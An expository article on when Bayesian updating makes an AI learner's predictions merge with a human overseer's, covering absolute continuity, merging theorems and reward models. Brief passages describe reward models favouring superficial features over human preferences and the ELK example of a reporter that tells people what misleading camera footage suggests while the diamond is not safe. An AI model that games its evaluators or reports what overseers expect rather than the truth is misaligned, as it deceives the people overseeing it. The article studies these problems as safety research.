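# When repeated human feedback makes an AI's predictions agree with its overseer's

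## The setting: a learner that predicts an overseer's judgments

Developers often want an AI system to follow human judgment in cases that no human has judged. They usually collect many human judgments of the system's outputs and train a model to predict what the judges would think of new ones. Whether this can work depends partly on an old question in probability theory: if two parties start with different beliefs and see the same sequence of evidence, when must their predictions come to agree? The answer depends on their initial beliefs and on what counts as agreement.

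A single person, the overseer, reads an AI system's outputs one at a time and approves or rejects each. Before each verdict, a second AI system, the learner, gives a probability of approval. It then sees the verdict and updates. The verdicts form a sequence x1, x2, x3, ..., called the judgment stream, which is infinite in the theory. The overseer could also be a group, and the verdict could be a score or a choice between two answers.

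The nearest thing to the learner in current practice is a reward model, which scores outputs roughly as a human judge would. Developers then train a language model to produce outputs that score well. *DualEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, reports how often two reward models picked the answer a human had preferred from a pair. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary reward model did so 74% of the time and a public one 60%. On 120 mathematics prompts, the figures were 88% and 71%. Guessing would give 50%, since ties were excluded, and 100% is not a realistic target because people disagree about such pairs. These models had finished training and were tested on a fixed set of prompts, whereas the learner in the theory keeps updating indefinitely.

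### Probabilities over whole streams

Before the first verdict, the learner has a prior P, which is its starting probability distribution over complete streams. P gives a probability to "the first three verdicts are approve, approve, reject", and also to statements about the entire future, such as "in the long run the overseer approves 65% of outputs". Any statement of this kind, true of some streams and false of others, is called an event.

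One easy way to build such a prior is to mix a few hypotheses about the overseer. Suppose the learner considers only a lenient overseer who approves 90% of outputs and a strict one who approves 50%, with each verdict independent of the rest. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, so it first predicts a 70% chance of approval. If the overseer approves, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to approval, which yields 0.45 for lenient and 0.25 for strict, and then divides both by their total so that they sum to one. The lenient hypothesis rises to 64%, the strict one falls to 36%, and the next prediction is 76%. If the overseer rejects the output instead, the strict hypothesis rises to 83% and the prediction drops to 57%.

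The same thing happens to the streams themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the operation into steps: drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then rescale the others by a common factor. After a first approval, every stream that begins with a rejection is gone, and the surviving possibilities keep their old ratios to one another. The next prediction is then a simple fraction:

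P(approve next, given x1, ..., xn) = P(x1, ..., xn, approve) / P(x1, ..., xn)

So P already determines how the learner will respond to anything the overseer might do, including how fast it learns and what it notices. Rescaling also leaves any hypothesis that starts with zero probability at zero. If the real overseer approves 65% of outputs, the learner with two hypotheses will never discover this. It will settle on the strict hypothesis, which fits better than the lenient one, and keep predicting 50%.

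Theorems in this area hold "with probability one", which is slightly weaker than "certainly". If an overseer decides by tossing a fair coin, the chance of n approvals in a row is (1/2)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so with probability one a rejection eventually comes. An endless run of approvals is still possible, because every particular infinite stream of judgments has probability zero and one of them must occur.

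It also matters whose probabilities the phrase refers to. A learner convinced that the overseer approves 90% of outputs, independently each time, assigns probability one to approvals making up 90% of verdicts in the long run. If the real rate is 65%, the actual probability of that outcome is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about theorems on merging opinions. These theorems show that the two parties must be certain their opinions will merge, but the opinions might still not merge.

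The remaining tool, total variation distance, measures how far apart two forecasts are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the learner gives an 80% probability to approval of the next output, while the overseer, asked in advance, gives 60%. They differ by 0.2 on both "approve" and "reject", so the distance is 0.2. A distance of 0 means that the forecasts are identical, and a distance of 1 means that one forecast gives probability 1 to some event to which the other gives probability 0.

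The distance depends on how many future verdicts it covers. Suppose the learner and the overseer both keep those figures for every future output and treat the verdicts as independent. Over the next two verdicts, the learner gives two approvals a probability of 64% and the overseer gives them 36%, so the distance is already 0.28. Over the entire future it is 1, because the learner is sure that the long-run share of approvals will be 80% and the overseer is sure that it will be 60%.

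Parties who learn can close the gap, but much faster for the next verdict than for the whole future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with a simulation, follows a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. Here, heads stands for an approval. Neither party knows the rate, and neither starts by ruling out any rate between 0 and 1. After k approvals in n verdicts, the sceptic's prediction is (1 + k)/(9 + n) and the optimist's is (8 + k)/(9 + n), so they begin at 11% and 89%. After 600 verdicts, their predictions for the next one differ by barely a percentage point, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99. They still disagree about the long-run approval rate. The sceptic gives a probability of about 62% that it is below roughly 64%, while the optimist gives about 38%.

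### What "agreement" can mean

A learner's predictions can match the process that actually generates the verdicts. Suppose the overseer approves 60% of outputs in the morning and 70% late in the day, when tired, without noticing the difference. A learner matches this process if it predicts a 60% chance of approval in the morning and 70% late in the day. In this reading, Q, the distribution we compare with P, gives the actual probabilities of the verdicts, which perhaps nobody knows.

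Reward models provide some evidence of how a learner can fail to match the overseer's judging process. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models of human preference on pairs of answers built to isolate superficial features, such as needless length. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features correlated positively with what the trained models preferred (r = +0.36) and slightly negatively with what people preferred (r = −0.12). Because the test pairs targeted known weaknesses, the 39.4% figure does not estimate the error rate on ordinary outputs. The results show that a model can predict many verdicts correctly on a different basis from the judges'.

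The learner's predictions can instead match the overseer's own forecast of the verdicts. People can be wrong about what they will approve: the overseer who tires may expect to be equally strict at all hours. Q is then an opinion. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins read their 1962 theorem this way, in a passage that Parmigiani (2012) reproduces in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. P and Q summarise the opinions of two individuals who, under a condition on their priors, are certain that enough shared observations will bring their opinions close together and keep them there. Neither individual has to be right. If learner and overseer both assume that the approval rate never changes, they can converge on 65% while the real rate rises and falls every day. If the learner accounts for the tiredness, its predictions will match the process and therefore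 differ from the overseer's forecast.

Predicting an overseer's judgments correctly is different from being right about the world. Suppose the outputs are summaries of long documents, and the overseer approves those that seem accurate. Of 100 summaries, 70 are accurate. The overseer approves 65 of these, and also 15 of the 30 inaccurate ones, whose errors concern pages the overseer did not read. A learner that predicts every verdict correctly will predict 80 approvals, including 15 for inaccurate summaries. The overseer may have predicted the same 80 approvals, so that learner and overseer agree perfectly, but those 15 summaries are still inaccurate.

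More feedback of the same kind does not help. If the unread pages were changed so that the 15 summaries became accurate, every verdict would stay the same, so the learner cannot tell from the verdicts which case it is in. Therefore, even if the predictions match both the process and the overseer's forecast forever, that does not imply they are right about anything except verdicts.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, builds its main example on this gap. An AI system predicts what cameras will show after various actions, some of which tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is happening. *ELK Proposal* works with a version in which a "reporter", a component that answers questions, has to tell people whether a diamond is safe. One possible reporter translates what the predicting system has worked out about the diamond. Another predicts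 what a human would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both answer every training question correctly, so training does not favour the first. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. The second reporter then gives the human's mistaken answer, which is still a correct prediction of the human's judgment.

Most of the theory concerns only verdicts. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers a match with the overseer's forecast, or with the real process if Q is taken to be that process. Results on agreement about the next verdict alone also allow either reading of Q. The real process is the standard of comparison in work on priors that never converge to the truth, on sets of hypotheses that omit the real overseer, and on learners that ask only when unsure.

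When two parties reach agreement by exchanging predictions, a subject that goes back to the game theorist Robert Aumann, their opinions agree with each other. QuantEcon contrasts Aumann's agents, who share a prior and have private information, with those of Blackwell and Dubins, who have different priors and share their information. Correctness about the world becomes pressing once somebody uses the predictions to select outputs, because an output can then be selected because it looks good. Experiments on trained language models can test directly whether predictions are correct when the experimenters know the right answers.

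### Where the question came from

The idea that shared evidence should bring opinions together predates the theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1877 treated it as a kind of scientific objectivity, though for plain beliefs rather than degrees of belief. Blackwell and Dubins gave it a mathematical form in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. The paper generalises a narrower result by one of them about the digits of random numbers, and it introduces two individuals with opinions only towards the end, as an interpretation of the mathematics. Parmigiani condenses the theorem to "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data", where the condition in parentheses matters most.

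Game theorists took up the subject thirty years later to study infinitely repeated games, in which each player has to predict opponents who are also learning. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if the players' initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate predictions of play. The players then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer had already extended the 1962 theorem to several senses of merging, with infinite games and dynamic economies in mind, in a 1992 working paper that was published two years later as *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*. More recently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a framework for AI agents that learn alongside one another, cites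 Blackwell and Dubins.

In November 2022, Johnston (2022) extended the argument to AI systems trained on human text. *When can a mimic surprise you?* considers models that learn to predict text and then write by sampling from their own predictions. Johnston suggested that a person who has learned from the same material might be able to forecast what such a model will write, and developed the idea in a follow-up post in May 2023. Here the overseer predicts the machine, but the same theorem applies. As far as Johnston knew, nobody had proposed merging of opinions as the explanation before. He put a 45% probability on the central claim, that fine-tuning (further training towards a chosen goal) can keep a model roughly in line with the person's expectations. He granted that the condition on the two priors is hard to check, and he had little idea how fast people and models converge in practice.

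## When agreement on the whole future is guaranteed

The condition that Johnston found hard to check is absolute continuity. Let P be the learner's distribution over whole judgment streams and Q the overseer's forecast of the verdicts. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In other words, the learner assigns positive probability to every event to which the overseer does, though the two probabilities can differ widely.

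Both then watch the same verdicts and update by Bayes' rule. After n verdicts, each has a forecast of everything still to come. Call the total variation distance between these two forecasts d_n. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is:

If Q ≪ P, then d_n → 0 as n → ∞, with Q-probability one.

This is strong merging, in which the distance bounds the disagreement on every event at once. The two parties therefore end up close on the next verdict, the next thousand verdicts and the long-run approval rate. The theorem does not assume that the verdicts are independent or that the overseer's standards stay fixed. The original version also requires P to have a proper conditional forecast after every record. The online exposition *Understanding the merging of opinions* notes that every distribution over streams of coin tosses meets this requirement. The same is true of distributions over streams of approvals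 and rejections.

If Q is instead the real process, the theorem implies that the learner's forecasts become accurate, as Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions*. The condition is then harder to meet, as the coin example below shows.

### Who can be sure of agreement

"With Q-probability one" means that the overseer is certain of agreement, though the learner may not be. In an exercise from QuantEcon, adapted here to verdicts, the overseer considers all approval rates between 0 and 1/2 equally likely, while the learner allows any rate between 0 and 1. The learner considers everything in the overseer's forecast possible, so Q ≪ P. But the learner also gives probability 1/2 to rates above 1/2, which the overseer rules out.

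In this case the distance d_n equals the learner's current probability that the rate is above one half. QuantEcon simulated 40 streams with rates drawn from the learner's prior. After 3,000 verdicts, the distance was within 0.004 of zero on every stream with a rate below one half, and within 0.004 of one on every stream with a rate above it. At the start, the overseer is certain that their forecasts will come to agree, while the learner thinks there is an even chance that the distance will approach one, its maximum.

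So the party with the broader prior is the less confident one. For both to be certain, P ≪ Q must hold as well, which means that they regard exactly the same events as possible (mutual absolute continuity). In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove more generally that an agent who meets only a weaker condition must be certain that the two parties will either reach consensus or polarise, but need not be certain which.

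### A proof from likelihood ratios

The standard proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two parties gave to the record so far:

Z_n = Q(x1, ..., xn) / P(x1, ..., xn)

The ratio starts at 1. Suppose the learner now gives approval a probability of 80% and the overseer gives it 60%. An approval multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a rejection multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. Under the learner's probabilities, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the ratio's expected next value is its current value. A process with this property is called a martingale, and Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one.

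If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P (Q ≪ P), there is a ratio Z, defined on complete streams, whose integral over any event under P is Q's probability of that event. Z_n is then the learner's current expectation of Z, and it converges to Z.

After n verdicts, the overseer's forecast differs from the learner's by a factor of Z/Z_n on each possible continuation. The total variation distance is half the average amount by which this factor differs from 1, so

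d_n = E_P[ |Z − Z_n| given x1, ..., xn ] / (2 Z_n)

where E_P is an average taken with the learner's probabilities. We can check this on the example above. There Z is 2 on streams with a rate below one half and 0 on the others. If the learner currently gives probability q to the higher rates, then Z_n is 2(1 − q) and the numerator works out to 4q(1 − q). The distance is therefore q, as it should be.

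The proof now has to show that the denominator stays away from zero and that the numerator shrinks to zero.

- **Denominator.** Z_n converges to Z. Averaging Z over the streams where Z = 0 gives zero, so those streams have Q-probability zero. By the overseer's probabilities, the denominator therefore approaches a positive number.
- **Numerator.** The gap between Z_n and Z closes, but a few improbable continuations with an enormous Z might keep its average large. To deal with these, cut Z off at some level M. The part below M is bounded, and for a bounded quantity the average gap closes too. In the limit, the part above M adds at most twice the excess of Z over M. Z is finite, so this excess disappears once M is large enough.

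The proof doesn't guarantee that the distance falls at every step. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes in which the distance starts at 0.20, the overseer expects it to rise to 0.23 after the first observation, and it drops to zero after the second.

Shared evidence can have a larger effect on a single question. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person gives a claim a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. Both consider a coin fair and unrelated to the claim, so both give a probability of 50% to the event "the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and it lands tails". After they see the coin land heads, they give that event probabilities of 10% and 90%. The total variation distance between them is 0.8 both before and after the toss, because they disagreed about the claim all along. A developer who tracks agreement on one question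 could easily mistake this change for a failure of learning.

### A proof from bets

Miller and Sanchirico (1996) found the original proof elegant but unintuitive. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, they give a proof by contradiction that needs little more than a law of large numbers.

Suppose Q ≪ P but the forecasts do not merge. Then, for some fixed gap ε, the overseer gives positive probability to a set D of streams on which the two parties disagree by more than ε infinitely often. Each time, they can find a disputed event that a finite number of verdicts will settle, such as "at least seven of the next ten outputs are approved".

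The learner and the overseer bet on the event. Let p be the learner's probability for it and q the overseer's, with p larger than q. If the event happens, the overseer pays the learner (2 − p − q)/(p − q). If it does not, the learner pays the overseer (p + q)/(p − q). For example, if the learner gives the next approval a probability of 80% and the overseer gives it 60%, the overseer pays 3 after an approval and the learner pays 7 after a rejection. The learner expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1, and the overseer expects to gain 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1. Each side's expected gain is always exactly 1, and no payment exceeds 2/ε.

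The parties settle each bet before making the next. Whatever happened in earlier bets, each side still expects to gain 1 from the new one, so the results are uncorrelated under each side's own probabilities. Since the payments are also bounded, a law of large numbers applies. The learner is certain that, on streams in D, its average gain will approach 1, while the overseer is certain that the learner's average gain will approach −1.

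The overseer gives the event "the stream is in D and the learner's average gain approaches −1" the same positive probability as D, but the learner gives it probability zero. That contradicts Q ≪ P, so the forecasts must merge.

The proof works even if nobody places these bets. Their advantage over the likelihood ratio is that they turn a lasting disagreement into a specific event that one party considers possible and the other considers impossible.

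### The converse

Absolute continuity is also necessary if the learner gives positive probability to every finite record that the overseer considers possible. This milder condition is called local absolute continuity. Without it, the learner might see a record on which it cannot update. Pomatto and colleagues prove necessity when every finite record has positive probability under P. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, credit Kalai and Lehrer's 1994 paper with a proof of necessity.

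With ordinary probabilities, suppose the learner gives some event probability zero and the overseer gives it 10%. The learner's probability stays at zero whatever the verdicts are. The overseer's probability may change with the verdicts, but its average over all possible records, weighted by the overseer's own probabilities, stays at 10%. The distance d_n is at least as large as the gap on this one event, so its average never falls below 0.1. If d_n went to zero with Q-probability one, its average would also go to zero, because d_n cannot exceed 1. So the forecasts do not merge.

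If local absolute continuity holds, assuming Q ≪ P amounts to assuming strong merging. Miller and Sanchirico think this makes the theorem less compelling, because the condition is much harder to satisfy than it looks.

### The sceptic and the optimist

QuantEcon's two coin-watchers satisfy the condition. The sceptic's prior over the approval rate p is a Beta(1,8) distribution, with density 8(1 − p)^7, and the optimist's is Beta(8,1), with density 8p^7. Both spread their probability over every rate between 0 and 1, so they regard the same events as possible and the theorem applies in both directions.

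The distance between their forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between their current opinions about p, because they agree about everything else given p, and the long-run share of approvals would reveal p.

The theorem does not cover the simulated path described earlier, on which the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 verdicts. The theorem allows exceptions that have probability zero under the priors. Both parties gave probability zero to every exact long-run rate, including the fixed 65% rate QuantEcon used to generate the path, so the streams generated at that rate fall within such an exception.

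The forecasts converge on this path for a different reason, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. With enough data, each party's opinion about p is close to a bell curve centred near the observed share of approvals, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. The centres of the two curves are 7/(n + 9) apart. This gap shrinks faster than the width, so the curves eventually overlap almost completely. The distance between the forecasts is then roughly 5.85/√n. Exact calculation gives an average distance of 0.255 after 500 verdicts and 0.058 after 10,000.

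To get runs that the theorem does cover, QuantEcon drew a fresh rate from the sceptic's prior for each of 80 paths:

| Verdicts | Mean distance | Paths with distance below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.489 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0.299 | 68% |

The five slowest paths all had approval rates below 0.4%. The optimist had given such rates almost no prior probability, so it needed a great many rejections before it considered them plausible. In the long run, the mean distance on runs of this kind falls as 14.7/√n, where n is the number of verdicts, so halving it takes four times as many. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so two parties can meet its condition and still differ by 0.3 on some question about the future after 2,000 verdicts.

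Their assessments of the past do not merge either, since merging concerns only predictions about the future. After 600 verdicts on the 65% path, the optimist had given the record about 59 times the probability that the sceptic had. This likelihood ratio settles at a value that depends on both priors and is generally not 1.

The fixed coin also shows why it matters what Q stands for. If Q is the real process, with a rate of exactly 65%, then Q ≪ P fails for both parties. Each party's forecast of the whole future stays at distance 1 from the truth forever. The two forecasts still merge with each other, and both parties' predictions for the next verdict still converge to 65%.

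### Two people who are each certain

Suppose instead that verdicts are independent, and one person is certain the approval rate is 30% while another is certain it is 75%. Each rules out the other's rate, so absolute continuity fails, and their forecasts never change. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, as it does for the fixed forecasts of 80% and 60% described earlier, although their forecasts of the next verdict differ by only 0.45 in QuantEcon's calculation.

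In the betting proof, they would make the same bet on every output. The second person would receive 2.11 after each approval and pay 2.33 after each rejection, and both would expect to gain 1 per round forever. If the real approval rate were 52.5%, both would be wrong to expect a gain, because they would only break even.

Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, uses this kind of betting to prove a theorem that does not assume absolute continuity. Two forecasters repeatedly announce forecasts of the whole future. A third party bets play money against each of them at the odds they announce, and must never go into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy which guarantees that either the two forecasts converge in total variation or the bettor's capital grows without limit against at least one forecaster. In the last example, the bettor would win without limit against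 at least one of the two people, and against both if the rate were 52.5%. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) had already given explicit strategies for several related results.

Vovk's version of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers cases that the original leaves open. He describes two forecasters who agree on everything except two events. The first forecaster gives one event a one-in-a-million chance and considers the other impossible, while the second does the reverse. Their disagreement is tiny, but the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply because neither forecast is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Vovk's theorem also does not require the successive forecasts to come from a single prior. But its guarantee is weaker, because the forecasters may disagree forever, provided that the bets discredit at least one of them. The result also holds only in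 the limit, and Vovk knows of no version for whole-future forecasts that gives a bound after a finite number of verdicts.

### A shared record, learned with certainty

Both parties must also update on the same record. If the overseer remembers verdicts that never reached the learner, the theorem does not apply, even if their priors were identical.

A comment on *Understanding the merging of opinions* raises the related problem of an unreliable source. Charlie tosses a coin repeatedly and reports results to Alice and Bob. Every result he reports is heads. Alice and Bob consider three explanations: the coin is fair, the coin always lands heads, or the coin is fair but Charlie reports only heads. Alice starts with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and Bob with 40%, 20% and 40%. Both soon drop the first explanation. Alice ends up two-thirds sure that the coin always lands heads, and Bob ends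 up two-thirds sure that Charlie reports only heads.

The commenter is only partly right that this violates the theorem's premises. Alice's and Bob's forecasts of Charlie's reports do merge, since both come to expect heads every time. But they still disagree about the coin, and further reports can't resolve that. Similarly, a learner and an overseer who both see a log containing only approvals could agree perfectly about future log entries and never agree about how often the overseer rejects an output.

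Bayes' rule also assumes that the learner is certain of each verdict it sees, but feedback is often less clear. For example, the overseer might write "fine, I suppose", leaving the learner 80% confident that this means approval. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, in which the learner works out what it would believe under each reading and then averages the results, weighting each by the new probability of that reading.

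P_new(A) = P_old(A given approve) × P_new(approve) + P_old(A given reject) × P_new(reject)

The learner with two hypotheses, lenient and strict, would move to 64% for lenient after a definite approval and to 17% after a definite rejection. After the ambiguous comment, it would move to 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 17%, or about 55%.

*Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to uncertain evidence, provided the evidence is "solid". Stewart and Nielsen set out the conditions. Q ≪ P must still hold, and after each piece of evidence both parties must assign the same probabilities to its possible readings. In the example, the overseer's comment would have to leave both at 80%. Two further conditions limit how those probabilities can change. Events that were very improbable under the prior must stay improbable throughout, by a uniform standard,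 and a party's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

Merging generally fails if the evidence is "fluid", meaning that the probabilities it leads to still depend on each party's initial probabilities. Huttegger therefore expects lasting disagreement between rational parties in many situations. This is a limitation for learning from free-text comments, which a learner and an overseer may well interpret differently.

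Vovk gives the simplest example of failure. If no verdict is ever settled, two forecasters can repeat their original, very different forecasts forever, and neither is discredited because no bet ever pays out. Vovk recovers merging by also requiring that the two forecasters' forecasts for each fixed, finite stretch of verdicts converge. Then either their forecasts of the whole future converge too, or the bettor again gets rich against at least one of them.

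### Countable additivity and the testing of forecasters

The last premise is that probabilities are countably additive. This means that if no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Most working statisticians assume this, but some theories of rational belief, including Leonard Savage's, require it only for finitely many events.

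Pomatto and colleagues show how the theorem fails without it. In a version with verdicts, the overseer expects to reject the first output with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on, and is therefore certain that approvals will never stop. The learner gives this forecast probability 1/2. It gives the other 1/2 to the overseer behaving this way until some date and then rejecting everything. The learner is completely undecided about the date and gives each date probability zero.

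Absolute continuity holds because the overseer's forecast is one half of the learner's prior. But after any number of verdicts, the learner is still sure that the switch, if there is one, lies further ahead, so past approvals are never evidence against a switch. The learner keeps giving endless approvals a probability of 1/2 while the overseer gives them 1, and the gap stays at 1/2. A countably additive prior would rule this out, because it must give some dates positive probability. As those dates passed without a switch, the learner would come to doubt that one was coming.

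Pomatto and colleagues connect this failure to the practical problem of telling an informed forecaster from a bluffer. A tester asks a self-proclaimed expert for a complete forecast of the stream and decides in advance which finite records would make it fail. The test must be fair to honest experts, so anyone who reports their true opinion should expect to fail with probability at most ε, say 5%. A bluffer can pick a forecast at random from a list designed to beat the test.

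If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's theory allows, the bluffer can beat every such test. By randomising, the bluffer can pass with probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the verdicts are. If the tester accepts only opinions that merge with every forecast absolutely continuous with respect to them, there is a fair test that no bluffer can be sure of beating. The tester picks one stream in advance, for example endless approvals. For each forecast, the tester finds a run of approvals long enough that the forecast gives it less than a 5% chance, and rejects the forecast if that run occurs. The bluffer randomises over a finite list of forecasts, so after a long enough run of approvals the tester will have rejected all of them.

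That protection is modest, since it catches the bluffer only if the long run of approvals happens. The result also depends on the bluffing, because when forecasters report their opinions honestly, a tester can reject a bad one whether or not it has the merging property.

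## How demanding absolute continuity is

Absolute continuity requires that the learner not rule out anything the overseer considers possible. With finitely many possible streams, the learner could meet this requirement by giving each one some probability. But there are uncountably many infinite streams, and no distribution can give positive probability to more than countably many of them. Every learner therefore rules out a great deal, and merging depends on whether that includes anything the overseer considers possible.

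### Giving every finite record a chance

A learner can secure local absolute continuity by giving every finite record of verdicts a positive probability, but this does not guarantee that its forecasts will approach the overseer's. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives an example. Suppose the learner treats each verdict as the toss of a fair coin, while the overseer forecasts approval with probability 1/3 each time, independently. Both give every finite record a positive probability, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, as it does for any two people who are certain of different approval rates. The two distributions are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under one of them and zero under the other.

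The learner in this example uses the uniform distribution, which makes all records of the same length equally likely. Miller and Sanchirico point out that this is a very strong assumption over infinite streams, though it can seem neutral because every distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform one when there are finitely many possibilities. Over infinite streams, the uniform distribution gives probability zero to every long-run approval rate except one half, and to any lasting tendency to approve more often after a rejection. The learner's prediction also never changes, because after any n verdicts its probability of approval is (1/2)^(n+1) / (1/2)^n = 1/2, even if the record is a million approvals in a row.

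Miller and Sanchirico describe the full condition for absolute continuity in terms of statistics. If the learner is certain that a statistic of the stream will settle at a particular value, the overseer must be certain of the same value. This must hold for every statistic that one can calculate from the stream, such as the share of approvals among all outputs or among every seventh output.

### How fast a bias must fade

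For independent verdicts, a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 shows exactly how similar the two distributions must be. Let p_m be the learner's probability that the overseer approves output m, and q_m the overseer's own, both strictly between 0 and 1. The Hellinger affinity of the two forecasts is

ρ_m = √(p_m q_m) + √((1 − p_m)(1 − q_m))

ρ_m equals 1 if the two forecasts of verdict m are identical and falls as they move apart. Kakutani's dichotomy concerns the sum of 1 − ρ_m over all verdicts. If the sum is finite, each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and if it is infinite, they are mutually singular. The likelihood ratio Z_n from the proof of merging shows why. Under the learner's probabilities, the average of √Z_n is the product ρ_1 × ... × ρ_n. When the sum is infinite, this product goes to zero. Z_n then goes to zero on all the streams that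 the learner expects, so the overseer must expect entirely different streams.

Suppose the learner always predicts 50%, while the overseer's probability of approval is 50% plus a bias b_m that fades, perhaps because people are lenient when a task is new. For a small bias, 1 − ρ_m is about b_m²/2, so absolute continuity depends on whether the squared biases have a finite sum. It holds for a bias of c/m, because the sum of c²/m² is finite, but fails for a bias of c/√m, because the sum of c²/m grows without limit, although very slowly.

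With c = 0.2, the bias at verdict 10,000 is 0.002 percentage points if it shrinks like c/m, and 0.2 points if it shrinks like c/√m. Both are small, but the slower decay makes the distributions mutually singular. One statistic that separates them scores each approval +1/2 and each rejection −1/2, divides the score of verdict m by √m, and divides the sum over n verdicts by ln n. The overseer is certain that this statistic tends to 0.2, while the learner is certain that it tends to 0. The two expected values are three standard deviations apart only after about 10^24 verdicts, so absolute continuity can fail because of a difference too small to detect in practice.

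QuantEcon makes the same comparison for numerical scores that follow a bell curve. If the two parties' expected values for the m-th score differ by 2/m, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls to 0.08 after 100 scores. If they differ by 2/√m, that distance stays at 1, even though the forecasts of the next score converge.

Real verdicts are rarely independent, and learners change their predictions over time. A theorem of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev covers this case, and Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) restate it for streams of two symbols in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*. If both parties give every finite record positive probability, Q ≪ P holds exactly when the sum of 1 − ρ_m is finite with Q-probability one, where ρ_m now compares the two parties' forecasts of the next verdict given the record so far.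 Absolute continuity therefore requires these forecasts to approach each other fast enough to keep the sum finite.

With ordinary estimation, a learner's errors shrink too slowly for absolute continuity. When it estimates a fixed approval rate of 65% from m verdicts, its error is typically about 0.48/√m, and the squares of these errors add up to infinity. This also explains why neither of QuantEcon's coin-watchers ever matches the real process over the whole future. According to QuantEcon, when verdicts are independent and the rate is fixed, absolute continuity with respect to the real process requires a prior that gives positive probability to that exact rate. With such a prior, the learner's probability for every other rate shrinks exponentially, and its errors shrink with it.

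### Priors chosen at random

Miller and Sanchirico (1997) prove in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that two priors chosen at random, without being designed to be compatible, merge with probability zero. They treat a prior as an infinite table that gives, for each finite record of verdicts, the probability that the next verdict is an approval. Any way of filling the table with numbers strictly between 0 and 1 produces exactly one prior. Bayes' rule does not restrict how the entries for different records relate to each other, so we can choose a prior at random by filling the table at random.

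Let Q be any process that gives every finite record positive probability, and suppose the learner's prior P is then chosen in this way. With probability one, P and Q are mutually singular, and the learner's predictions of the next verdict have zero probability under Q of converging to the correct probabilities. This rules out even weak merging, which requires only agreement about the next verdict. The same is true of two priors chosen independently.

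"Typical" needs a definition here, because no uniform distribution exists over infinite tables. Miller and Sanchirico require the randomly chosen entries along every stream to meet at least one of two conditions:

- **No piling up.** Take all bands of probabilities of some width, such as 64% to 66%, and find the band that contains the largest share of the population's predictions after n verdicts. As the bands get narrower, this largest share must go to zero, at least for infinitely many n.
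- **Independence.** Entries far apart on the stream must be nearly independent of each other, and their variance must not shrink to zero.

For example, suppose each member of a population is certain of some fixed approval rate, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their predictions do not cluster around any value, and two people chosen at random have zero chance of holding the same rate, so they never agree. In another population, a separate coin toss sets each entry of each person's table to 1/3 or 2/3. The predictions of two such people will always continue to differ by 1/3 about half the time.

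Both conditions exclude populations that learn from frequencies. The predictions of the sceptic and the optimist are only 7/(n + 9) apart after n verdicts, whatever the stream. If everyone in a population has priors like these, their predictions end up in the same narrow band. "Typical" therefore means, more or less, that opinions stay spread out however much evidence arrives, which is uncomfortably close to the conclusion. Miller and Sanchirico made much the same complaint about absolute continuity.

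The theorem does support Miller and Sanchirico's broader point that Bayes' rule alone gives no reason to expect agreement. Agreement has to come from something the priors have in common. They would use experimental evidence about how people learn to decide what restrictions to place on priors.

### Giving the truth some prior weight

The usual reply is to restrict the learner to a countable list of hypotheses. The processes that a computer program can simulate form such a list, since every program is a finite text. The learner can then give every hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. Let Q be the real process, and suppose it is on the list with weight w. Then

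P = wQ + (1 − w)R

where R is the weighted average of the other hypotheses. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. The learner's probability for any event is at least w times the real one, so Q ≪ P and strong merging follows.

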